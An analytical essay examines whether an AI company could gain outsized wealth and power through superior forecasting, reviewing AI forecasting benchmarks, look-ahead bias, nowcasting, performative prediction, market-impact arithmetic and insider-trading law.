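The companies also ran the tests themselves, and the right answers were never public, according to the headline of The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests*. An answer counted as right if it matched what Bridgewater's investors thought, but they can agree about which articles matter and still be wrong about the market. Forecasting tournaments and trading results are better tests of whether a view of the market is right.

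### From people to economies

To forecast the economy, a company doesn't need to know what will happen to each person, because much individual luck cancels out in a total. Suppose each of a million workers independently has a 3% chance of losing their job this year. An analyst who can't say who will be laid off can still expect 30,000 layoffs, and will rarely be wrong by more than about 350. Cantrell and colleagues found a small effect of this kind in their survey, where scales that combined several answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes.

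The assumption fails in a recession, which raises everyone's risk at once. The errors then all go in the same direction, and it doesn't help much to add records on more workers who are all living through the same recession. An analyst needs records of more recessions to learn how they start. The United States has had about a dozen since the Second World War, and thirty years of perfect records on everyone in the country would include only three. Detailed records would add many local slumps, such as a town losing its main employer, but these don't necessarily spread the way a national banking crisis does.

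The patterns can also change over time. Cantrell and colleagues note that they trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same years, which probably made the results better than a forecaster could expect when predicting a later period. A company with a one-off copy of government files would have this problem from the start, and it would get worse every year.

Fresh records can also show what is happening now. A fall in the income tax that employers withhold from wages could reveal a slump weeks before the official statistics do. But the Treasury already publishes daily totals of its receipts and spending, so only the breakdown by industry, region or firm would be exclusive. That breakdown might be valuable to a trader, but it is a smaller advantage than foreseeing the slump months ahead.

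### Prediction and cause

Stanger claims that a model could learn how policies affect outcomes, but none of these tests measured that ability. She writes that with Medicare records, a model could find treatments "that succeed where others fail". The obstacle is confounding, where something else affects both which patients get a treatment and how well they do.

An operation that has no effect can seem to save lives. Suppose 5% of fit patients and 25% of frail patients die within a year, whether or not they have the operation. Surgeons prefer fit patients, so out of 100 of each, they operate on 80 fit patients and 20 frail ones. Nine of the 100 people who had the operation die, compared with 21 of the 100 who didn't, so it seems to more than halve the death rate. Records on 100 million patients would show the same gap and only make the analyst more certain of it. If the records showed who was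 frail, the analyst could compare equally frail patients and the gap would disappear, but billing data often doesn't capture frailty well.

The misleading pattern would still be useful for prediction. As long as surgeons keep choosing patients the same way, someone who has had the operation really is more likely to survive the year. The forecast goes wrong when a government acts on it by paying for everyone to have the operation.

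The same caution applies to the what-if questions that Liu and colleagues want researchers to ask their model. If a user deletes a divorce from someone's history, the model can estimate what usually happens to people with otherwise similar records and no divorce, but those people may differ from that person in ways that nobody recorded. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr and colleagues (2025) make the related objection that Centaur moves towards a model of behaviour with no account of the thinking behind it.

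A defender of Stanger could reasonably reply that full records make natural experiments easier to find. In a natural experiment, a rule or an accident decides who gets something, so the people who get it are otherwise much like those who don't. Suppose a family qualifies for a benefit if it earns less than $30,000. Families earning $29,900 and $30,100 are nearly identical, so if the children in the first group later do better at school, the benefit is the likely reason. If one family in a thousand is within $100 of the cutoff, a survey of 10,000 families would include about ten of them, while records on 100 million would include about 100,000. More data therefore helps a great deal with natural experiments, even though it soon stops improving ordinary predictions.

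Governments sometimes create even better natural experiments. In 2008 Oregon had more applicants than places in its Medicaid programme, so it drew names by lottery. Economists could then compare the winners with the losers.

AI agents could search decades of programme rules for cut-offs like these far faster than economists can. But if they tested 1,000 cut-offs that made no difference, about 50 would seem to matter at the usual 5% significance level, so the agents would need to check each finding on fresh data. Even a sound result from families near $30,000 would show only what the benefit does for people like them, not what would happen to wages and rents if the government gave it to everyone.

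A technology company can also run experiments by showing different versions of a page or an answer to randomly chosen users. These give it evidence, not found in tax records, about what makes people click or buy. But it can't randomise tax rates or benefit rules, so to learn about their effects it would still depend on government records of cases where similar people happened to face different rates or rules.

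## How well can AI forecast events and the economy?

The third premise requires AI to forecast better than both the best people and market prices, which combine the views of everyone who trades. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months. They were also about as accurate as prediction markets, where people bet on events, so their owners learned little from them that a rival couldn't learn by looking up the price. There is less evidence on how well AI forecasts the economy, and it is weakest for the recessions and crises that would matter most.

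### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities forecast and what happened. For *N* yes-or-no questions it is:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the probability forecast, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If someone gives each of ten events an 80% chance and eight of them happen, each of those eight adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the other two adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the average is 0.16. A forecaster who said 100% every time would have scored 0.20, and one who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe.

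A score means little unless it is compared with another on the same questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models about events on the betting site Polymarket without letting them search the web. On events that happened after the models were trained, four versions of Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Those scores are better than 0.25, but someone who gave every question the same probability, the overall share of yes answers, would have scored 0.216.

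A small difference in score can reflect a useful advantage. If an event has an 80% chance and the market price implies 70%, the market's expected score is 0.17, compared with 0.16 for someone who knows the true chance. The gap is 0.01 because an error in a probability raises the expected score by the square of the error, here 0.1². An investor would value a ten-point advantage highly, but distinguishing it from luck would take about 250 questions like this one, and several of the tests below had fewer.

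### AI against the best people

The most prominent comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 report on the institute's own contest. ForecastBench's dataset questions are about how a published series, such as a share price or an economic statistic, will move, and its market questions come from prediction platforms. The institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters, people who consistently rank among the best in forecasting tournaments. The top AI system was from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed. The figure was about 15% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are consistent with equal accuracy,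 but also with a modest lead for either side.

Such systems usually combine a frontier model with a program that guides its research. Cassi's program breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking a similar system whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. It put the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, a company could buy 100,000 forecasts for $800,000.

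Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He withdraws that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. This speed may matter more than accuracy to the argument about power. An AI company could ask its own system about every town, supplier and committee vote, which is more than any government could ask superforecasters. Rivals can buy similar systems, though, so speed alone doesn't favour one company.

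Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human forecasts on ForecastBench all date from July 2024. The superforecasters also rarely updated their answers and worked mostly alone, although they normally do better in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

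The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions during the same contest. It combines the ten best bots into one team and compares it with a team of ten professionals. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were better. If the professionals gave a 70% chance to something that then happened, a score of −20 is like the bots giving it 57%, and a score of −1.25 is like the bots giving it 69%.

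| Contest | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then almost closed the gap with the professionals. In spring 2026, nine of the ten individual professionals still finished above every individual bot on the 99 shared questions. The professional team also did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

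### AI against the market

ForecastBench's market questions come with a recent market price, so a system can do well by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 entries with that price. It found that 442 did significantly worse and that none demonstrably beat the price after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on 57 questions where the market scored 0.100 (lower is better).

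Dominus also compared runs of the organisers' own models with and without the price, using an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9, so most of these models' apparent skill came from the price, and their own reasoning made the result slightly worse.

Newer systems seem able to match the market's forecast without looking it up. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions as they stood on 1 July 2026. The agents could search a news archive and a version of the web with prediction-market sites filtered out. On the 54 questions with a Polymarket price, six models scored within about three index points of the market, and the best three scored slightly above it. Without any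 search, all eight scored below it.

That test also shows that much remains uncertain to both. Across all 287 questions, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier score of about 0.173, only 31% below the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a 50% forecast would have, with or without search. For instance, when published box-office forecasts all overestimated a film's opening, the agents that searched found the same wrong consensus.

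The 2026 football World Cup provided a clean test of AI forecasting because nobody could have trained a model on the results. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to forecast all 104 matches. All four chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. None beat the market's Brier score of 0.469, though the best model came close at 0.471. These scores add the errors for a win, a draw and a loss, so they aren't comparable with Brier scores for yes-or-no questions. Giving each result a one-third chance would score 0.667.

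The models' agreement weakens Stanger's argument more than their failure to beat the odds does. If four competing companies' models reach nearly the same forecast from the same public information, none has an advantage over the others. To gain one, a company would need private information or a much better model, and these contests were not designed to test either. Companies also don't have to enter their best systems in public contests, so the results can't rule out a stronger private one.

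### Why tests on past events mislead

Testing a model on past events would be much quicker than waiting for new ones, but its training data may include the outcomes. The resulting false accuracy is called look-ahead bias. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) explains that the model will indirectly "know the future". This can happen even if the model doesn't remember a particular figure. For example, training text that describes 2022 as a year of high inflation can influence a forecast supposedly made in 2021.

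In *ChatMacro*, an inflation study that Klement had discussed earlier, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) measured how large the effect can be. They asked GPT-4 Turbo every hour from May 2024 to June 2025 to forecast American inflation. The outcomes didn't exist yet, so the model couldn't have seen them. The researchers also asked it to pretend the date was earlier and to use nothing published later. They compared its estimates for the current month with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, a regional bank of the US central bank, the Fed.

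For pretended dates before April 2023, roughly when the model's training data ended, its mean squared error was 2.2 times the Cleveland Fed's. For later pretended dates the ratio was 12.8, and in the live test it was 7.3. The Cleveland Fed's accuracy didn't fall in the same way, so a change in the economy is unlikely to explain the drop in the model's accuracy.

The leak is especially clear in the model's inflation forecasts for May 2022. When the researchers told the model that it was May 2021 and asked about inflation a year later, 17.5% of its forecasts were exactly 8.6%, close to the actual figure of 8.53%. Inflation had not gone above 5% in the ten years before May 2021.

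*Fake Date Tests* (2026) found that models sometimes use information about later events even when told to ignore it. A claim that an AI "would have predicted" the inflation of 2022 is therefore almost worthless unless the AI's training ended before then. *ChatMacro* tested GPT-4 Turbo, which was already an old model by 2026 and had no web access in the main test, so the paper is more useful as a guide to testing AI than as a measure of how well the latest systems forecast.

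### Inflation, growth and crises

Live tests of newer models are more favourable. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let four AI agents search the web and estimate 16 American statistics every hour until each one's official release. Economists call this nowcasting, because the estimates are for a month or quarter that is under way or has just ended. The test covered releases from December 2025 to early May 2026, including growth, inflation, jobs and housing.

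The researchers gave most weight to the statistics that usually move share prices most. A score of zero means an agent did as well as the median forecast of the economists Bloomberg surveys. GPT-5 tied with the economists, at +0.004, and the other three agents scored below zero. The agents beat the economists on production and housing but did worse on consumer spending and prices. Two measures of inflation and one of retail sales accounted for 87% of the average agent's shortfall.

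In simulated bets on economic growth, three of the four agents did better than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, and only the New York Fed's nowcast beat all four. The researchers later tried a team of agents, in which one coordinated, one researched and one checked the result. Over July and August 2026, the team scored +0.020, compared with −0.080 for a single agent using the same model. This result is promising, but two months contain few data releases.

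These agents were estimating figures that statisticians had not yet published but that people's spending and hiring had already mostly determined. Forecasting inflation a year ahead is much harder. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) reports that American professional forecasters underestimated the following year's inflation by an average of 3.9 percentage points in the six quarterly surveys from early 2021 to spring 2022. The paper's neural network would have underestimated it by less than half a point on average. But the network's typical error was 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 for a simple formula that extended past inflation. The researchers also designed the network after the inflation surge, when they already knew what kind of episode it had to handle.

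Forecasters have an even worse record on recessions. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund found in *How Accurate Are Private Sector Forecasts?* (2001) that economists had predicted only two of the world's 60 recessions in the 1990s a year in advance. Nobody has been able to test a modern AI agent live on the start of an American recession, because the last one began in 2020. Even a perfect record on monthly statistics wouldn't show that an agent could predict a recession, since most months resemble the month before.

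Financial crises are more predictable than this suggests. *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), by Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson and colleagues, found that countries where credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years had about a 40% chance of a crisis within the next three years, compared with about 7% in normal times. A company could use such warnings to find fragile economies, as Stanger fears. But the study used historical data that other researchers could obtain, and nobody could tell from a 40% chance over three years which month to act.

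### What better data did for the Federal Reserve

The nowcasting test gives limited evidence on the value of private data. Four of the five Fed nowcasts used essentially public government data, and only the Chicago Fed's unemployment estimate added private sources. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated bets on unemployment, the best AI agent, using only what it could find on the web, finished ahead of the Chicago Fed. This result covers one statistic over two months, and the Chicago Fed's private sources are far less extensive than the records Stanger has in mind.

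More detailed data can help when the economy changes quickly. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) compared a model that used microdata, the individual records behind a total, with one that used only past inflation. The microdata model was less accurate at every forecast length before 2020, but more accurate at 23 of 24 afterward, with errors up to about 40% smaller on the longest forecasts. Most of this advantage came from predicting that inflation would gradually fall. Neither model predicted the rise of 2021–22, and the simpler one began to do better again once inflation had settled.

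The best historical precedent for a single institution with superior economic information is the Fed itself. Its staff prepare confidential forecasts before each policy meeting and publish them about five years later. The economists Christina and David Romer (2000), in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, used the published forecasts to see whether the Fed had known more than commercial forecasters. They estimated how best to combine the two:

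actual inflation = *a* + *b* × Fed forecast + *c* × commercial forecast

If each forecast contained useful information that the other lacked, both *b* and *c* would be above zero. The Romers found that *b* was close to one and *c* close to zero, so someone with both forecasts would have done best to ignore the commercial one almost completely. That is a large forecasting edge for the Fed. The Romers thought the most likely reason was the amount of work the Fed put into forecasting, rather than secret data.

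Antonello D'Agostino and Karl Whelan found in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (2008) that the Fed's edge over private forecasters had shrunk in the period from 1992 to 2001, when it was better only at forecasting inflation, and only over very short periods. In *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (2023), Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson questioned later evidence that investors learn about the economy from the Fed's decisions. They argued that the Fed and private forecasters were mostly reacting to the same public news.

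The Fed's position gave it little protection against a large forecasting mistake in 2021. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) shows that the projections of the Fed's policymakers, the Cleveland Fed's nowcast and the main private surveys all missed the surge in inflation. Most of these forecasts began to move up only in the second half of the year, when prices were already rising fast.

This precedent makes Stanger's third premise plausible, but it is evidence against the idea that an edge maintains itself. Private forecasters caught up with the Fed without access to its confidential work. The Fed's edge apparently depended on analysis, which others could learn to do. An AI company's edge could last longer if it depended on records that nobody else could obtain or approximate.

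### Limits that more data can't remove

Some errors come from events that leave no trace in the data beforehand. A forecaster could not have predicted from 2018 tax or health records that a new coronavirus would close much of the world economy two years later. Such events add to the minimum error from luck and missing variables, which also limits predictions about individuals. A company can reduce the problem by assigning some probability to pandemics and wars, but it can't predict when an event will happen if its causes don't exist yet. Other shocks leave private traces, such as officials' messages about a planned invasion, and a company would need those messages rather than the population's payment records to predict them.

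Another limit arises because people change their behaviour when policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas made this point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists now call it the Lucas critique. Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what workers expected when they agreed their wages:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While workers expect 2% inflation, each extra point of inflation in the records will come with half a point less unemployment. A government relying on those records might try to keep unemployment at 3% by keeping inflation at 6%. That would work only until workers expected 6% and asked for higher wages. The term in brackets would then become zero, and unemployment would return to 5% with inflation still at 6%.

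With millions more records from the years of 2% inflation, a forecaster could measure the old relationship more precisely but still wouldn't see that it was about to break. Lucas thought economists should instead model people's aims and how they form expectations. Records that cover several changes of policy would help with this, because they show how people adapted each time. But a country has only a few major changes of economic policy in a generation, so here too the number of people in the records matters less than the number of episodes.

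### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also alter the event it concerns. If the Fed believes a warning of recession and cuts interest rates, the recession may not happen, and the warning will look wrong. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of this in *Performative Prediction*. A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it is about, because people act on it. They measured its error with what they called performative risk:

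PR(θ) = E<sub>*z*∼*D*(θ)</sub>[ℓ(*z*; θ)]

Here θ is the forecasting model, *z* is an outcome, ℓ is the error, such as the squared error in the Brier score, and E is the average over outcomes. The outcomes come from *D*(θ), the distribution that results once people have reacted to the model, rather than from a fixed distribution *D* as in ordinary forecasting. Changing the forecast therefore also changes the outcomes it is meant to predict.

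A published forecast can cause a bank run. Suppose a well-known company publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 10%, depositors ignore it and the true chance is 2%. If it is 10% or more, they all withdraw their money and the bank certainly fails. Forecasts of 2% and 100% would therefore both be correct. Perdomo and colleagues call such forecasts performatively stable, because a forecaster who sees the resulting outcomes has no reason to change the forecast.

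The expected Brier score is 0.0196 for the forecast of 2%, because the bank occasionally fails anyway, and a perfect zero for the forecast of 100%. A company that cared only about its accuracy would do best by causing the run. The example is simplified, but withdrawals can spread quickly. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day after several venture-capital firms had advised startups to move their money.

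This weakens the objection that society is too unpredictable for one company to dominate. A sufficiently large company might make its forecasts come true instead of having to discover the future. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner (2022) studied this possibility in *Performative Power*. They defined a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour or data that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm. In symbols:

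*P* = max<sub>*f*</sub> (1/*n*) × Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*))]

The sum adds up, over the firm's *n* users, the distance between what each user *u* does now, *z*(*u*), and what they would do if the firm took action *f*. The maximum selects the action with the greatest effect. A firm with little performative power can hardly do better than predict what people would have done anyway, while a firm with a lot can reduce its errors by steering people's behaviour.

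Suppose 60% of a shopping site's customers choose brand A and the rest choose brand B. If the site knows nothing else about them, it can forecast a 60% chance of A for every customer, which gives a Brier score of 0.24. If it then lists A first and 90% choose A, a forecast of 90% scores 0.09. The site's predictions have improved, although it has learned nothing new about any customer. Its performative power is at least 0.3, because at least three customers in ten changed their choice.

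Hardt and colleagues showed that competition can reduce this power, because customers can leave a firm that steers them toward things they don't want. Power over a shopping page also doesn't automatically extend to a whole economy. The Fed sets short-term interest rates, which gives it far more influence over inflation than any AI company has, yet it couldn't keep inflation in 2021 as low as it had forecast.

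Damaging an economy may take much less power than keeping it stable. Keeping inflation low depends on the decisions of millions of firms and households over several years, while a run on a weak bank can start with a few large depositors. A company with good forecasts could find a weak bank and publish a warning that makes it fail.

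## How much wealth could better forecasts bring one company?

Some people say they have already made large profits from AI forecasts. In July 2026 Alexander described meeting two startup founders at a prediction-market conference. One told him that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events. The other claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander acknowledged that the stock-market result could be luck, but he believed both founders.

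### Skill or luck?

Luck alone could produce the Kalshi result, though rarely. A gambler with no skill who makes fair bets has at most a 35 in 2,000,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, or about 1 in 57,000, whatever the betting strategy. If 57,000 people tried it, about one would succeed, and we would hear only about that person. Kalshi has far more customers than that, although few of them keep betting all their winnings.

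In this case there is separate evidence of skill. *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) puts the winnings at roughly $1.9 million and names the trader as Theo Summer, a founder of Preseen. Preseen's bot came first out of 164 in one forecasting tournament and third out of 1,283 in another. Agarwal has invested in Preseen, but other people keep the tournament scores.

Even a skilled trader couldn't continue at that rate. If Summer multiplied his $2 million by the same factor over the next seven months, he would have $114 billion, far more than Kalshi's customers have at stake at any one time.

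The stock-market claim came from the forecasting company FutureSearch, whose own figures make it look weaker. In August 2025 its AI estimated what each company in the S&P 500 share index was worth. FutureSearch then made simulated bets on the shares that looked cheapest in each industry and against those that looked most expensive. FutureSearch (2026) reports that the simulated portfolio gained 27.5% over the following year, compared with 23.5% for the index. That is before commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares.

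Investors judge such results by alpha, the return left after subtracting what a portfolio earned by moving with the market. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* gave the portfolio's alpha as 21% a year in May 2026, but by August it was 10.9%. FutureSearch's simulated bets on Kalshi gained 49.8% in under six months, while those on Polymarket lost 19.6% in under four. Its real-money account on Kalshi was up 5.9% after two months. These results vary too much over such short periods to measure skill.

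### Tests on the stock market

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI models a simulated million yuan each to invest in 300 large Chinese companies from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. They tried to remove look-ahead bias by replacing company names and dates with codes, but left the price and volume histories intact. The models could use tools to look up market data before placing orders, which went through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs.

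The researchers checked the disguise by asking ten models to identify the stocks and dates. Even with five guesses at the stock and a margin of seven trading days on the date, no model got both right more than 1.5% of the time. In another check, they gave one model a list of stocks and no market data. It traded when it saw the real names and kept its money in cash when it saw only codes.

They then split each return into the part that came from picking particular stocks and the parts that came from the whole market or from common styles, such as buying shares that have recently risen.

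| Model | Total return | Contribution of stock-picking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | −4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +0.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | −7.4 |
| *Chinese share index (CSI 300)* | +36.9% | – |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | −13.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +8.3% | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | −43.0 |
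| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | −61.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −77.8 |

The total returns are medians over several runs and the contributions are averages, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

Klement concludes that AI is still some way from making stock-pickers more productive. Half the models beat the index, but only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from its choice of stocks, and that gain was close to zero. However, the models had no access to news, company accounts or private records, so the test is weak evidence of what exclusive data would be worth.

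Adding news didn't help in an American test. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six small and mid-sized models 91 times on stock prices from 2020, 2022 and 2026. None of the runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. Wang also tested two of the models without headlines, or with headlines about the wrong company, and they did about as well as with the correct ones. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so one good year is weak evidence of a model's skill.

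AI agents trading with real money have done no better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two large groups of agents trading cryptocurrencies, including 3,505 that used their owners' money for three weeks. Neither group showed any edge in predicting which way prices would move.

The best evidence on the other side is a live test in *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026). Every trading day from April 2025, a model searched the web and scored about 1,000 of the largest American companies. Buying each day's top 20 would have earned about 50% by January 2026, compared with 26% for the index. After adjusting for market movements and common investment styles, the gain was 0.184% a day. A result this strong would occur 1% to 2% of the time if the model had no edge.

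The advantage shrank quickly when Chen and Pu included more than the top 20, and the model couldn't identify future losers. Stock-pickers in general were also beating their benchmarks at rates not seen since 2007, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s Smart Money Wins as Tariff Whiplash Grips Markets* (2026). Because the model used only the public web, any rival could have run the same search.

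### How prices absorb a forecast

A forecasting edge also loses value as people trade on it. If a company learns that a $100 share will soon be worth $110 and starts buying, the price rises, and other traders can infer that a buyer knows something they don't. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that this process has a limit. Prices can't reveal everything that informed traders know, because then nobody would pay for information and there would be none for prices to reveal.

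In their model, each trader can either pay a cost *c* to learn something about a share's return or just watch the price. The price is an imperfect guide because it also moves with random changes in the supply of shares. As more traders pay, it becomes a better guide and paying becomes less worthwhile. When some traders pay and others don't, the two groups end up equally well off, and:

exp(*a* × *c*) = √(Var(return | price) / Var(return | information))

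*a* measures how much traders dislike risk. The right-hand side is the ratio of the uncertainty faced by a trader who sees only the price to that faced by a trader who paid for information. If *a* × *c* is 0.1, the ratio is about 1.105, so the trader who sees only the price faces about 10.5% more uncertainty. If AI makes analysis cheaper for everybody, *c* falls and the gap narrows further.

But the model assumes that anyone can buy the information. If only one company had it, rivals couldn't compete the profit away. The company would still have to deal with the effect of its own trades on prices.

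### How large trades move prices

Market impact is the price movement a trader causes against itself by buying or selling. For a large order it roughly follows a square-root rule:

price movement = *Y* × *s* × √(*Q*/*V*)

*Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the value of the shares normally traded in a day, *s* is the share's daily volatility (roughly, its typical daily movement) and *Y* is a constant close to 1. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) tested the rule on eight years of trades by every account in the most actively traded Tokyo stocks. The best-fitting power averaged 0.489, very close to a square root, and *Y* averaged 0.84. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports that the price movement doesn't depend on how long the order takes, so trading slowly doesn't avoid the cost. *Market Impact in a Latent Order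 Book* (2018) treats the rule as a good first approximation.

Suppose a company correctly expects a share to rise by a fraction *e* more than the market does. If *Y* is 1 and the price follows the same curve throughout the order, its profit from buying *Q* dollars' worth is:

profit = *eQ* − (2/3) × *s* × *Q*<sup>3/2</sup>/√*V*

The company should stop buying once its own orders have raised the price by *e*. That happens at *Q* = *V*(*e*/*s*)², where the profit is *Ve*³/(3*s*²).

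For a share with $1 billion of daily trading, volatility of 2% and an edge of 0.5%, the most profitable trade is $62.5 million, which earns about $104,000. Market impact uses up two-thirds of the edge. Doubling the edge to 1% multiplies the profit by eight, to about $833,000. In practice the company would earn less, because these figures assume that its forecast is right on average, that nobody else trades on the same information, and that it can later sell at the forecast price without fees or further impact.

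Small edges earn very little because profit grows with the cube of the edge. With Chen and Pu's 0.184% edge, the best trade in the same share would be about $8.5 million and earn around $5,200. Making that trade in 20 such shares every trading day would earn about $26 million a year. A new 0.5% edge every day in 1,000 such shares would earn about $26 billion a year, but those shares would make up roughly the entire American stock market, and no published test has found an edge nearly that broad.

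Rare, large surprises are much more valuable to forecast, and an AI company can cause one itself. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the chipmaker lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors reacted to a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's founder also co-founded a hedge fund, High-Flyer, though no public evidence shows that the fund bet against Nvidia. If Nvidia had $30 billion of daily trading and 3% volatility, someone who foresaw the fall could have sold $1.5 billion of borrowed shares and made about $250 million. That trader would have needed advance knowledge of one product and its effect, not records on the whole population.

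### The Medallion fund

The best example of a lasting edge is Medallion, a hedge fund run by Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that Medallion earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and more than $100 billion in total. It made a huge number of trades, and one of its leaders said it was right on only about 50.75% of them.

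A company might keep an edge over its rivals for a long time. The Medallion fund's staff kept their methods secret and stayed ahead for three decades, whereas the Fed's forecasting edge over private economists shrank within a decade.

The company might not be able to increase its bets, though. Renaissance closed Medallion to outsiders and has kept it to around $10 billion by paying out the profits. At 66% a year, $10 billion would grow to more than $1.5 trillion in ten years, so the managers evidently believed that a much larger fund would earn lower returns. Renaissance's funds for outside investors, which can hold far more money, have done much worse. In 2020 the largest of them lost about 19% while Medallion gained 76%.

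### Using forecasts outside the market

A defender of Stanger's argument can accept all of this and reply that the wealth would come mainly from uses other than trading. A company can use forecasts to decide what to build, which firms to buy, which suppliers to trust and when to act. Market impact limits these decisions much less, because the company isn't placing orders on an exchange where everyone can watch the price.

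Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each planned to invest more than $100 billion in 2026, much of it in datacentres. If a better demand forecast kept one of them from wasting 5% of $100 billion, the company would save $5 billion, as much as it would gain from 48,000 of the $62.5 million trades. With better forecasts, it could also order chips before a shortage or sign a long electricity contract before prices rise. An AI company can see how its own customers' use is changing, so its largest forecasting edge may well be in predicting demand for its own services.

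Acquisitions can bring large gains too. Suppose a company pays $13 billion for a firm that the stock market values at $10 billion, and its forecast that the firm is worth $20 billion proves correct. The company gains $7 billion from one decision. But the firm's owners may guess why the company is so keen and ask for more, or a rival may bid. A company also makes few decisions of this size, so it would take years to find out whether its forecasts were good or just lucky. And a good forecast of demand is worth little if the company can't get its datacentres built on time.

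### What the law forbids

A company can legally trade on better analysis of public data, or of private data that it has the right to use for trading. American insider-trading law generally applies when someone uses important nonpublic information in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty to an employer.

Two analysts at the bank Capital One broke this law. They searched the bank's records of customers' card payments to estimate retailers' sales before the retailers announced them. By trading on these estimates, they turned about $150,000 into $2.8 million in three years. A jury found them liable for fraud in 2016. The case is good evidence that exclusive payment records can help a trader make money, at least on a small scale. The law is less clear about a bank or AI company that trades on its own customers' data, and much would depend on what it had promised them.

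Leaked government data is riskier to use, because a 2012 law confirmed that insider-trading law covers federal officials. But in 2022 a federal appeals court threw out fraud convictions over leaked plans for Medicare payment rates, because it found that the plans were not the government's "property". Prosecutors can still use other laws. The European Union's rules are broader and apply to anyone who trades on what they know, or should know, is inside information.

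American law also usually lets a company trade other firms' shares based on its own plans, so an AI developer could bet against a firm it expects its next product to harm. The developer's employees couldn't do this for themselves without permission.

Laws against market manipulation cover deception, including false rumours and orders that a trader intends to cancel. A company that bet against a bank and then published a false warning about it would break these laws. If the warning were honest, the company would probably be acting legally, even if the warning caused a run.

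### Compared with selling AI

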